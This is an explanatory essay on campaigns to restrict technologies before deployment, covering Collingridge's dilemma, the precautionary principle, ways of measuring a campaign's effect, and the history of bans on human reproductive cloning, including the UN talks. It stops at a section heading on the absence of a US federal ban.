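# Campaigns against technologies that have not yet been deployed

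## What makes a campaign anticipatory

An anticipatory campaign is an organised effort to restrict a technology before it comes into general use in the place where the campaigners want it restricted. Over the past few decades, such campaigns have opposed human reproductive cloning (making a child who is genetically a near copy of a living or dead person), genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe, and experiments in solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, for example by releasing particles in the stratosphere). The newest aims to stop companies from building superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Most of the great protest movements of the twentieth century, by contrast, opposed things that already existed, such as the nuclear weapons that governments had built, tested and twice dropped on cities.

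### The stage scale

A new technology tends to pass through five stages: an idea, a laboratory result, a field test, a first sale and general use. A campaign counts as anticipatory if it starts at any of the first four. Deployment, meaning regular use or sale outside research, begins around the fourth stage, so a late anticipatory campaign may start when the first products are already on sale.

| Target | Stage reached | What a campaign could still prevent |
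|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Laboratory result: cloned animals and cloned human embryos, no confirmed birth | The first birth |
| Solar geoengineering | A few small field tests | Larger tests, and use |
| GM crops in Europe, late 1990s | First sale in Europe, commercial farming in America | Widespread planting |
| Superintelligence | Idea, though weaker AI is in general use | Its construction |
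| Nuclear weapons since 1945 | In the arsenals of several states | Further building, testing and firing |

Solar geoengineering has long been near the top of that list of stages. Gruener (2026) writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that the first papers appeared in the 1960s, and that six decades later nobody can say whether the world could ever use stratospheric particles responsibly. This uncertainty supports the research programme Gruener is promoting, but others who work on the subject also disagree about how to proceed. More than 250 of them met in Reykjavik in October 2026 and remained divided over money, governance and deployment, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Even so, the start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants to sell to governments, as Young reported in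 *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026).

A technology's stage of deployment depends on the particular application and the place. Cloned sheep are at a different stage from cloned children, and genetically modified maize is at a different stage in Iowa than in France.

### A target that does not exist yet

Campaigners against nuclear weapons had survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to speak for them, fallout that scientists could measure in children's teeth, and military bases to camp outside. Human Rights Watch's *growing international movement against killer robots* (2017) describes the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons as opposing "existing weapons" and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes weapons that select and attack targets without human control, as opposing a "future threat". Whether a campaign is anticipatory depends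 on its specific target, not on the movement it belongs to. Swedes who campaigned in the 1950s and 1960s against a Swedish bomb opposed a weapon their government had not yet built, so their campaign was anticipatory by the definition above.

Campaigners against a technology that has not been deployed have to describe hypothetical victims, and audiences tend to give these less priority than actual ones. When diplomats first discussed blinding laser weapons in the 1970s, they treated them as weapons of the future, and napalm, which had already burned a great many people, seemed more urgent. Governments prohibited blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had taken them into regular service and after the Red Cross had convened four expert meetings about them. It probably helped that anybody could imagine going blind, even though the weapon was new.

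The evidence is also a forecast. Neither campaigners nor their opponents can prove whether the harm will occur, so much of the dispute comes to be about whose judgement deserves trust.

Campaigns that begin before a technology is deployed face less opposition. Prospective beneficiaries, such as Stardust, only expect to gain from the technology, whereas a restriction on one already in use would take away gains that people already have. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes environmental regulators as stuck pursuing products that firms have already deployed at scale, by which time economic and political interests have formed around their continued use. How much this difference in opposition explains which restrictions held is a separate question.

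### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The British historian of science David Collingridge put these two sides together in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society could still control it, but too little is known about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Once the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His shorter version appears in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Control becomes harder because of what Collingridge called entrenchment, as firms invest in the technology, other systems come to depend on it, and people arrange their lives around it.

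Some invented numbers show how the trap works. Suppose a technology will do 100 units of damage in general use, nobody knows this at the start, and stopping it at any stage prevents all the damage.

| Stage | Cost of stopping | Chance of harm on the evidence so far | Expected damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 3 | 2% | 2 |
| Laboratory result | 6 | 4% | 4 |
| Field test | 15 | 10% | 10 |
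| First sale | 45 | 40% | 40 |
| General use | 90 | 95% | 95 |

A government that acts only when the expected damage exceeds the cost of stopping will allow this technology at the first four stages and stop it at the fifth, at a cost of 90, when it could have done so earlier for 3.

The government's decision not to stop the technology at the idea stage was reasonable. If 2% is a fair estimate, then of 100 technologies that look like this one at that stage, two will do harm. Stopping all 100 would cost 300 units and prevent 200 units of damage. If the damage were 1,000 units instead of 100, the expected damage would be 20 units against a cost of 3, and the government should stop the technology at once. Campaigns that warn of catastrophe rely on this arithmetic, but the result depends on the 2%, and there is hardly any evidence for that figure at the idea stage. At 0.2%, the expected damage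 falls back to 2 units, which is less than the cost of stopping the technology.

Collingridge still thought some control was possible, and he recommended decisions that people can correct later. He advised keeping several technical options open, preferring those with low fixed costs, and looking for a low "control cost", his term for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but skip most of this advice. For campaigners, a moratorium, a halt meant to be temporary, is easier to defend on thin evidence than a permanent ban because it is easier to correct, but that also makes it easier to undo. Collingridge also wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but, as Genus and Stirling point out, he never explained how to identify them in advance. Identifying them is hardest when the technology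 has no users.

Regulators have since done better than the dilemma alone would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that they have coped well where a new technology brings a familiar hazard. A new engine, for example, still emits pollutants that chemists understand. They have also controlled dangers that arise in research itself. When some biologists feared in the early 1970s that recombinant DNA experiments might release dangerous organisms, a moratorium held while experts assessed the risk, and work resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Nobody knew much about the danger, but control was easier because public money paid for much of the research and the scientists knew one another. The article cautions that the absence of any disaster may reflect either sound judgement or luck.

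The same article is less encouraging about what it calls weakly defined technologies, where one name covers many activities with different risks, so a rule can easily cover too much or too little. Its examples include cloning, genetically modified organisms, climate engineering and artificial intelligence. The grouping is one scholar's suggestion, not a measured result, but it includes all four targets of anticipatory campaigns discussed here.

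*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI that is close to Collingridge's. Policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm, while those who act early may entrench measures that do not work. Collingridge's short formula leaves out this second risk, that a bad rule can become as hard to remove as a bad technology.

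### The precautionary principle

Campaigners who cannot wait for proof usually justify acting without it by appealing to the precautionary principle. The principle has many versions, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the two standard texts. In the weak form, which governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong form dates from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. They held that precautions should be taken whenever an activity raises a threat of harm to health or the environment, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof.

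Anticipatory campaigners have gone further than the Wingspread statement. In 2002 testimony on human cloning to a US Senate subcommittee, Brent Blackwelder, president of Friends of the Earth, argued that an activity with uncertain but significant risks should be prevented until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. That is nearly impossible to show for anything new.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes this testimony in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), where he objects only to the strong form of the principle. He considers the weak form sensible and important, but also a truism, since no rational society demands certainty before it acts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was harsher in 2005, when he argued that the weak form has no force because everyone already complies with it. The philosopher Daniel Steel reasonably answers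 that the weak form, taken seriously, rules out any decision method that leads to inaction whenever probabilities are missing, and that officials have in fact used a lack of proof as a reason to do nothing. But the weak form does not settle how much precaution is enough, so it cannot justify a ban without further argument.

Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle leads to paralysis, because every option carries some risk, including inaction, and a rule against risky options therefore forbids all of them. Alan Randall, an economist, replies that this objection holds only if any risk at all triggers the principle and if the dangers of acting and of not acting are roughly equal, and usually neither is true. His reply works for reproductive cloning, because refusing to clone a child endangers almost nobody, but it works badly for solar geoengineering. Joshua Elliott,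 whose programme organised the Reykjavik summit, told Heatmap that the world has passed every reasonable threshold for a safe climate future. Someone who believes that can call research into reflective particles a precaution as justifiably as an opponent can call a ban a precaution.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to defend a strong precautionary principle by limiting when it applies. He argues that people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when nobody can estimate the likelihoods, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, the threats are realistic, and the decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum they can secure. The last condition is the hardest to meet for advanced AI, because its developers promise enormous gains and many people care a lot about them.

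### Near neighbours and hard cases

Governments often take precautions without public pressure. American air-quality law requires "an adequate margin of safety", and officials apply it whether or not anyone is protesting. States also drop technologies for reasons of their own. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), lists radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states pursued or considered. The reasons ranged from cost and bureaucratic infighting to real concern about risk, and public pressure played a part in only a few cases. Maas argues that people underestimate how common such restraint is because unbuilt technologies get little attention and readers assume they would never have worked. If governments so often abandon technologies unprompted, a campaign that came before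 an abandonment may have had little to do with it.

Local protest against a site usually differs from an anticipatory campaign in that the protesters would stop if the project moved elsewhere, as most residents who object to a mast at the end of their road would. In Britain, vandals attacked GM test sites so often that the government tried to conceal their locations, according to an article that Sunstein cites. Each attack was local, but activists who wanted the crops out of British farming altogether would still have objected to a trial in the next county.

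GM crops fit the definition awkwardly because American farmers were already growing them commercially when Europeans mobilised. The European campaign qualifies because the definition depends on whether a technology is in use where campaigners want it restricted. An American campaign with the same slogans a few years later would not have qualified. The distinction matters because the seed companies and farmers with most to lose were largely overseas and could not vote in European elections. But the European campaigners were less anticipatory than the opponents of cloning, because GM fields and food already existed to be studied and tested, and forecasts of harm could be checked against American harvests.

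AI is harder to classify because it is already in wide use and its critics oppose a later version of it. The better view is that a campaign against superintelligence is anticipatory if it demands that nothing be built beyond a certain capability, because campaigners could win that demand without taking away anything people now use. The campaign would come too late to qualify if superintelligence were just the next release of an existing product. A campaign to remove chatbots from schools would not qualify. But the definition covers only a campaign's target, and campaigners against superintelligence still face the conditions of a technology in general use, since the companies that would build it already sell its predecessors and can earn money from each step towards it. Maas made a version of this point on Verfassungsblog in 2022, observing that past restraint often concerned projects with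 a distant, uncertain payoff and no profit along the way. Maas judged that feature absent or weaker in AI.

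## How to judge whether a restriction lasted and whether the campaign caused it

Whether a restriction lasted and whether the campaign caused it are separate questions that need different evidence. A government can repeal a restriction within a few years of the protest that won it, or keep one for decades for reasons that have little to do with the protest.

### Four tests of a lasting restriction

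A restriction has lasted if it still binds after the campaign has faded, governments have changed and the technology has improved. Four tests help show whether it has lasted: legal force, coverage, survival and compliance.

Legal force depends on whether a court or regulator can act against someone who ignores the limit. A statute usually has legal force, but a de facto moratorium, in which officials stop granting approvals although no law requires it, has much less because the same officials can resume approvals. Coverage is the share of the feared activity that the limit applies to. Survival means that the limit outlives the government that adopted it and still applies when people find a new way of doing the same thing. Compliance is how far the people under the limit obey it.

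The largest share of an activity that a law can stop is the share it covers multiplied by the rate of compliance. If a law covers 40% of an activity and people obey it in 90% of those cases, it stops at most 36% of the activity, and less if some of the work moves to where the law does not apply. Something like this happened after 1996, when the US Congress barred federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. According to the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg in *Differential Technology Development*, private funders continued to support the research, and US states provided their own funding to keep it from moving overseas.

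Maas writes on Verfassungsblog that for centuries nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England because people widely but wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The table lists that imaginary ban alongside three real restrictions that Sandberg discusses.

| Restriction | Legal force | Coverage | Survival | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bar on federal money for embryo research | Yes | Federally funded work only | Decades, with some loosening in 2001 | Apparently good |
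| Bans on recreational drugs | Yes, with heavy penalties | Wide, though chemists design new drugs to escape it | Decades | Poor |
| Treaty protocol on blinding lasers, in force since 1998 | Yes, for states that joined | Weapons meant to blind people, but not those that dazzle them or blind sensors | So far | Apparently good |
| England's imaginary sawmill ban | None | All mechanised sawmills | Centuries | High |

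No set number of years proves that a restriction will last. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied for the ban. Technical change can end a restriction much sooner. In the 1990s the US government tried to control exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, but the controls largely failed because people could copy the code anywhere.

Perfect compliance would be too strict a standard. Sandberg writes that "None of the bans have been watertight" in his examples, including the successful ones. He adds that bans deter research and commerce more easily than the technology itself, since most researchers work in the open and want funding and prestige, while criminals are already breaking the law. A restriction may therefore hold well in universities and poorly everywhere else.

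When hardly anyone wants to do what a law forbids, good compliance is also weak evidence that the campaign had an effect. Sandberg thinks the bans on human reproductive cloning succeeded simply because demand was very low. If he is right, a cloning law could pass all four tests even if the campaign for it changed almost nothing.

### What the campaign added

A campaign's counterfactual contribution is how much it changes the probability of a restriction. Suppose a ministry is considering a ban on a new technology. Its scientists are uneasy, so the chance of a ban is 40% even without a campaign. If a campaign raises that to 70%, its contribution is 30 percentage points.

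If the same year could be run 100 times with the campaign, a ban might pass in 70 of the runs. Suppose 40 of those bans would have passed anyway and 30 needed the campaign. Someone deciding beforehand whether to fund the campaign should use the 30-percentage-point increase in the chance of a ban. Someone looking back, who already knows that the ban passed, wants the share of the 70 bans that needed the campaign, which is 30 out of 70, or about 43%. This assumes that the campaign never prevents a ban that would otherwise have passed.

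Campaigns sometimes make ministers less willing to support a ban. If disruptive protests reduce the chance of a ban from 40% to 35%, the protesters' contribution is minus 5 percentage points. The ban may still pass, and the protesters will probably take credit if it does.

How much a campaign contributed also depends on which outcome one counts. A campaign might raise the chance that a university cancels one experiment from 20% to 65%, but raise the chance that nobody anywhere runs such an experiment in the next ten years only from 10% to 20%. The second outcome is closer to a lasting restriction.

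Nobody can observe these probabilities, because each history happens only once. Researchers have to infer them from the timing of decisions, the reasons decision-makers gave, and comparisons with places that had no campaign.

### Harrison's estimates

In 2023 Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had taken part in several AI protests, estimated that protest had contributed 30 to 60 percentage points to the cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard-led solar geoengineering experiment. Harrison's estimate for SPICE, a cancelled British experiment, was lower, at 10 to 30 points, because a conflict of interest over a patent also counted against the project. The estimate for the de facto moratorium on new GM crops in Europe in the late 1990s was 30 to 50 points.

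Harrison described spending two to four hours researching each case, although the GM figure could also draw on a separate, longer study. That is very little time to work out why a committee or a dozen governments changed course, and Harrison asked experts to point out what the work had missed. The ranges are one person's judgement. Their order may be more informative than the numbers, because there are stated reasons for ranking SPICE below SCoPEx but little to explain why the top of the SCoPEx range is 60 rather than 75.

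Harrison first measured influence as 100% minus the probability that the restriction would have occurred without protests. A reader soon pointed out that this wrongly treats the restriction as certain once the protests had begun. Its probability with the protests might have been 70%, or no higher than it was without them. In the ministry example, the original formula gives the protests a contribution of 60 percentage points, but the correct figure is 30. The formula overstates the contribution by the difference between 100% and the actual probability with the campaign, and nobody knows how large that difference was for SCoPEx or the GM moratorium.

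Harrison accepted the point and redefined the measure as a difference between two probabilities. Under the new definition, any estimate that somebody reached by subtracting from 100% would have to be lowered. Another reader added that political setting matters, because a government that answers to voters will respond to protests that an authoritarian one would ignore. An estimate for Sweden or France is therefore a poor guide to what the same protest would achieve in Iran.

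### The claim that technology always spreads

Some people think any such campaign must have almost no effect in the long run, because useful technologies spread whatever anyone does. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar describe a "seemingly immutable law" by which almost every foundational technology becomes cheaper and easier to use and ends up everywhere. They consider moratoriums on AI and synthetic biology unlikely, since states and companies will not give up so much commercial and strategic value on their own. They also see a danger in bans, because societies that stop innovating tend to become unstable. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and went on to run Microsoft AI, so he knows the industry well and has a stake in the answer. He is less fatalistic than this summary suggests. He writes that he would like nothing more than to be wrong, and although the first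 chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", a later one is titled "Containment Must Be Possible".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more careful version, which Sandberg quotes as the technology completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture sets no date, so it is consistent with long delays. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. A restriction that held for 170 years would also be consistent with the conjecture.

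Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), whose company Mechanize aims to automate all work, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that bans can only delay a technology. They point out that inventors often arrive at the same thing independently, as when lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. This is good evidence that somebody will invent a thing once its parts exist, but much weaker evidence that restrictions fail, because no government was trying to stop the telephone. They also discuss real attempts at control and concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but answer that one generation is too short a trial and that cloning would take many decades to give anybody a competitive advantage.

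In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies that nothing could refute this position. If people develop a technology, the position's defenders can count that as confirmation, and if people don't, they conclude that the technology never offered a decisive advantage. The objection is fair if defenders judge the advantage only after seeing whether people developed the technology. Barnett and his co-authors could answer it by predicting which technologies nobody will manage to restrict and giving a date for each prediction.

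Maas's 2022 list of abandoned technologies had already seriously weakened the general claim of an immutable law. He argues that the record of restraint is better than the rational interests of those involved would predict, and often better than people expected at the time. The list is much weaker evidence that campaigns work, because so few of the cases involved public pressure.

The economic incentive to develop a technology may also be weaker than it seems. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She thinks people who worry about AI tend to treat any incentive as irresistible and to dismiss any delay that must end, but a restriction that fails after thirty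 years still counts for the years it held.

### Resisted temptations

AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, looked for cases that test the inevitability claim more strictly than a list of abandoned projects can. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* includes a case only if some actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of concern about harms that would not fall directly on that actor. These criteria exclude inventions that were simply bad investments. They allow for cases involving protest, since the concern can come from other people who then pressure the actor.

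Few cases have gone through this procedure. In October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. A longer list of plausible but uninvestigated cases included GM crops in some countries and human genetic engineering.

Even in the cases that have been investigated, it is hard to say who was tempted to pursue the technology. Jeffrey Heninger's geoengineering study for AI Impacts, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates that putting particles in the stratosphere would directly cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and could save the world $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But a single large country would gain only around $10 billion a year. A coastal city could build levees for the same money or less, and the gain for an oil company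 looks marginal. Rick Korzekwa's AI Impacts summary of the three studies, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, calls this uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

Heninger's explanation also complicates Harrison's figures. He attributes the lack of outdoor experiments to two causes: most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, which kept public money away, and environmental groups campaigned against the experiments that did get funding. Even if campaigners stopped SCoPEx, they may have added little to the shortage of research, because the scientists' opposition might have caused it anyway.

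Korzekwa finds one mechanism that works against the supposed law of proliferation. Technologies normally get cheaper as people build more of them, and a restriction can interrupt that. Nuclear plants got cheaper this way until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and slowed the learning that would have lowered their cost. Opponents of geoengineering experiments object that nobody has shown the experiments to be safe, which is difficult to do without running any.

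### Two ways the record misleads

Maas noted that abandoned technologies tend to look unworkable in hindsight. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It was never built, and today it is easy to assume that it never could have been. Such hindsight makes a campaign seem less effective than it was. If a ban had a 40% chance without protest and a campaign raised that to 70%, the campaign added 30 percentage points. But if hindsight raises the estimate of the chance without protest to 65%, the campaign seems to have added only 5. Some abandoned projects really were hopeless, but the best protection against this bias is evidence from before the decision, such as budgets, patents and forecasts.

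Quick victories distort the record differently, as one of Harrison's readers suggested. A campaign that wins in a few months leaves few records, while a failing one can continue publicly for years. Suppose that 40 of 100 campaigns win after one year and the other 60 lose after ten. The winners account for only 40 of the 640 total years of campaigning. Someone who learned about campaigns in proportion to how long they lasted would think that about 6% succeed, when 40% do.

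Both effects make campaigners look weaker than they are, but the usual way of choosing cases has the opposite bias. Harrison looked for restrictions that protest might have influenced, and Maas and AI Impacts looked for technologies that somebody had held back. These searches are unlikely to find campaigns that achieved nothing. Cloning, GM crops and solar geoengineering attract attention partly because somebody restricted them. Comparing them can help explain why some restrictions held better than others, but it can't show how likely a new campaign is to win one.

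## Human reproductive cloning and prohibition in advance

The founders of Mechanize argued that bans can only delay a technology, but they conceded human reproductive cloning as an exception. Biologists have been able to clone a mammal from an adult's cell since 1996, but in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, Lin (2026) found no scientific evidence that anyone has cloned a child. Dozens of countries prohibited human reproductive cloning in advance, a few of them before most people had thought about cloning.

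### How cloning works

The method is somatic cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is an ordinary body cell, such as a skin cell, and its nucleus holds nearly all of an animal's DNA. A scientist removes the nucleus from an unfertilised egg, then fuses the egg with a body cell from the animal to be copied, usually with a pulse of electricity. The pulse also prompts the egg to divide as though a sperm had fertilised it. If this works, substances in the egg reset the new nucleus, switching on genes that the body cell had switched off, and an embryo starts to grow. The egg also contributes a little DNA from outside its nucleus, so the clone is only a near copy.

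Reproductive and research cloning differ in what happens to the embryo several days later. In reproductive cloning, the scientist transfers it to a womb. In research cloning, also known as therapeutic cloning, the scientist takes it apart for stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue and might one day supply transplants that match the patient. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, calls both names scientifically inaccurate. Both kinds begin with the same laboratory work, which later made them very hard to separate in politics.

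Scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland used nuclear transfer to make Dolly, a sheep born in July 1996, from an adult ewe's udder cell. Many biologists had thought that a mammal's adult cells were too specialised to develop into a new animal. When the team announced Dolly in February 1997, human cloning seemed close, because fertility clinics already routinely collected human eggs and placed embryos in women. But the team had fused 277 eggs with udder cells, obtained 29 embryos fit to transfer, put them into 13 ewes and got only one lamb. At the same success rate, with ten eggs per collection, one cloned baby would take about 28 egg collections and 13 surrogate mothers.

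### Who wanted a ban

Opponents of human cloning never formed a single movement, and they relied more on testimony, lobbying and lawsuits than on street protest. Their common objection was that cloning was unsafe. According to Langlois, even people who defend cloning in principle mostly accept that attempting it now would be unethical, given the poor success rate in animals and the risks to mother and child.

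Many opponents also feared that cloning would harm the child psychologically. Parents might expect the child to repeat a life someone else had already led, and the child might feel bound by knowing how that life went. Defenders of cloning appeal to reproductive freedom and hope for a new treatment for infertility. They can also point to identical twins, who share their genes and seem unharmed by it. This is a good reply to the objection that a clone would lack a unique identity, but a weaker one to the worry about expectations, because neither twin's life comes before the other's.

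Religious campaigners objected to research cloning as strongly as to cloned births. If human life begins with the embryo, a scientist who makes a cloned embryo and destroys it has created a human being and killed it. *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning* describes how the Pro-Life Alliance took the British government to court over whether the existing law on embryos covered cloned ones.

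Some feminists and progressives who supported abortion rights also wanted to halt research cloning because it needs large numbers of eggs, and women have to take hormones and undergo a surgical procedure to supply them. Some evidence to support this concern soon emerged in South Korea, where women gave eggs under coercion for Hwang Woo-suk's cloning research, which turned out to be fraudulent, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, a 2015 report by opponents of cloning.

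Scientists also campaigned, but for a narrower ban. Lorenzi, in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*, reported that 63 science academies wanted a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning but also wanted research cloning to stay legal. This position probably helped protect the stem cell work that many of their members cared about, and the academies gave up little by taking it, since hardly any members hoped to clone a child.

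Governments needed little persuading to oppose the cloning of babies. After the news of Dolly, President Clinton called human cloning "morally unacceptable", and Britain's fertility regulator soon said that the technique required a licence, which it would not grant for treatment.

### Laws before and after Dolly

The Australian state of Victoria banned human cloning in 1984, after a commission raised concerns about in vitro fertilisation (IVF), according to Relias Media's *Twinning/cloning laws are more regulated elsewhere*. One critic later complained that the wording was vague enough to hamper funding for gene therapy research. By the time of Dolly's birth, at least six countries had national laws restricting human cloning in some form. Under Germany's 1990 act, anyone who causes a human embryo to develop with the same genetic information as another embryo or person, living or dead, faces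 up to five years in prison.

These early laws are a reason not to give the later campaign too much credit. Legislators banned cloning before Dolly, when there was little to campaign against, usually in one clause of a broader law on embryos or fertility treatment. The chance of a ban without a campaign was therefore well above zero, at least in rich countries that were regulating IVF anyway.

International bodies took up the subject within months of Dolly. In November 1997, UNESCO adopted a declaration on the human genome. Under Article 11, practices contrary to human dignity, such as reproductive cloning, "shall not be permitted". UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008) describes the declaration as the first international instrument to prohibit human reproductive cloning, but the declaration does not bind member states. In 1997 and 1998, the World Health Organization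 passed resolutions against cloning people.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, produced the first treaty in 1998. Its protocol prohibits any attempt to create a human being who is genetically identical to another. It defines "genetically identical" as sharing the same nuclear genes, so the ban covers the method used to create Dolly, even though the egg contributes some DNA. The protocol does not define "human being", and the Dutch government added a statement when it signed that the term means a person who has been born, which kept research cloning out of the prohibition. Langlois reports that 23 of the 47 member states had ratified the protocol by 2016.

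*Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) is the best early count of national laws on cloning. It covers the 30 countries for which reliable information was available, of which 23 had national legislation on cloning and seven did not. None of the 30 had a law or guideline that permitted reproductive cloning. The countries differed on research cloning, which 17 did not allow and up to 13 possibly did. This last count is imprecise because some of the laws had gaps. Finnish law, for example, defined an embryo as the result of fertilisation, which nuclear transfer does not involve.

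Pattinson and Caulfield also listed each country's law with its date, which makes it possible to see when the bans arrived.

| Date of the law listed | Countries |
|---|---|
| Before Dolly | Spain, Germany, United Kingdom, Sweden, Austria, Iceland |
| 1997 to 2000 | Denmark, Mexico, Peru, Switzerland, Israel, Finland |
| 2001 to 2004 | Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Greece, Italy, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Russia, South Korea |
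| No national law by 2004 | China, India, Ireland, Luxembourg, Portugal, Thailand, United States |

The third group coincided with a series of announcements about cloning babies. The Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori promised to clone one in a country he would not name. In December 2002, Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelians, a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. Clonaid never supplied a DNA test, and no evidence of the child has appeared.

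Even if false, such claims can act as trigger events, which raise public concern whether or not they are evidence of the harm people fear. Isasi, Knoppers and colleagues (2004), in *Legal and Ethical Approaches to Stem Cell and Cloning Research*, list the Raelian and Antinori projects, along with Dolly and the Korean research, among the events that prompted governments to act. However, the Stanford law professor Henry Greely (2020) writes in *A real mystery* that countries with bans had generally passed them before the cloning efforts of the early 2000s. Pattinson and Caulfield's dates fit Isasi and her colleagues' account somewhat better, since 11 of the 23 countries have a listed law from 2001 or later, and Britain also added a specific ban on reproductive cloning in 2001. But some of the later laws replaced older ones, as in France, where the 2004 act amended one from 1994, and a parliament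 that passed a law in 2003 may have started drafting it well before the Raelians' press conference.

A sample of 30 countries with accessible laws also makes bans look more common than they are. UNESCO compiled a longer list in 2008, with newer laws from countries such as Brazil, Chile and Algeria, but warned that the list was incomplete. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*, an undated page by a progressive American campaign group, puts the number of countries with bans at about 46, less than a quarter of the world's countries.

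### The UN talks

France and Germany asked the UN in August 2001 to negotiate a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. Their proposal left research cloning for later, so that governments could start with the practice they all opposed. The United States and Spain wanted a single treaty against both reproductive and research cloning, and Costa Rica then drafted a version that would have required states to criminalize all human cloning.

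Supporters of the total ban feared that a treaty banning only cloned births would implicitly endorse research cloning. Countries such as Britain and Belgium, whose laws permitted the research, could not accept a total ban. Although every government involved wanted to prohibit cloned babies, each side behaved as if it preferred no treaty to the other side's treaty, which made no treaty the most likely result.

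In November 2003, the UN General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question of a cloning treaty for two years, a delay the Assembly later cut to one. In late 2004, the committee avoided another divisive vote by abandoning the treaty and turning to an Italian draft of a non-binding declaration. According to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005), the committee approved the text in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. Belgium had tried to replace the key paragraph, which opposed all forms of human cloning, but lost by 55 votes to 52.

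The UN General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 of the 191 members were absent, The Washington Times (2005) reported, so only 44% of the membership voted for it.

The declaration asks states to outlaw human cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. McCook's *UN bans reproductive cloning* reports that one diplomat called the text intentionally ambiguous. A government that sees nothing undignified in research cloning can read the sentence as permitting it, while a government that considers every embryo a human life can read it as a total ban. President Bush chose the second reading and said the international community had "spoken clearly". *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms*, from the religious campaign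 group C-Fam, called the vote a historic pro-life victory.

Britain voted against the declaration because it might amount to a call for a total ban, and said that British researchers would carry on as before. Norway, which prohibited both kinds of cloning at home, also voted no in the committee because it saw no merit in a declaration without legal force. Singapore's representative complained that governments had been unanimous about reproductive cloning until those who wanted to ban medical research hijacked the issue.

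Singapore had a point, since France and Germany would probably have got some kind of treaty without the demand for a total ban. The campaigners against research cloning may well have made a treaty less likely. They would not accept that as a criticism, because they saw a treaty that left scientists free to make and destroy embryos as a step in the wrong direction rather than a partial success.

UNESCO's committee of independent bioethics experts later tried to revive the treaty. Its working group recommended a binding convention in 2008, only further dialogue in 2009, and a convention again in 2010. By then, governments had lost interest. Langlois, who sat in on the meetings, heard one of the experts ask Germany and Brazil why they considered a treaty premature in 2010 after considering one timely in 2001. The committee worked by consensus, which in effect gave each member a veto, and it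 stopped pursuing the matter in 2011. In 2015 the experts called for a binding ban again, and government representatives were more favourable, but two years later Langlois found no sign that anyone had begun to draft it.

### Why the United States has no federal ban

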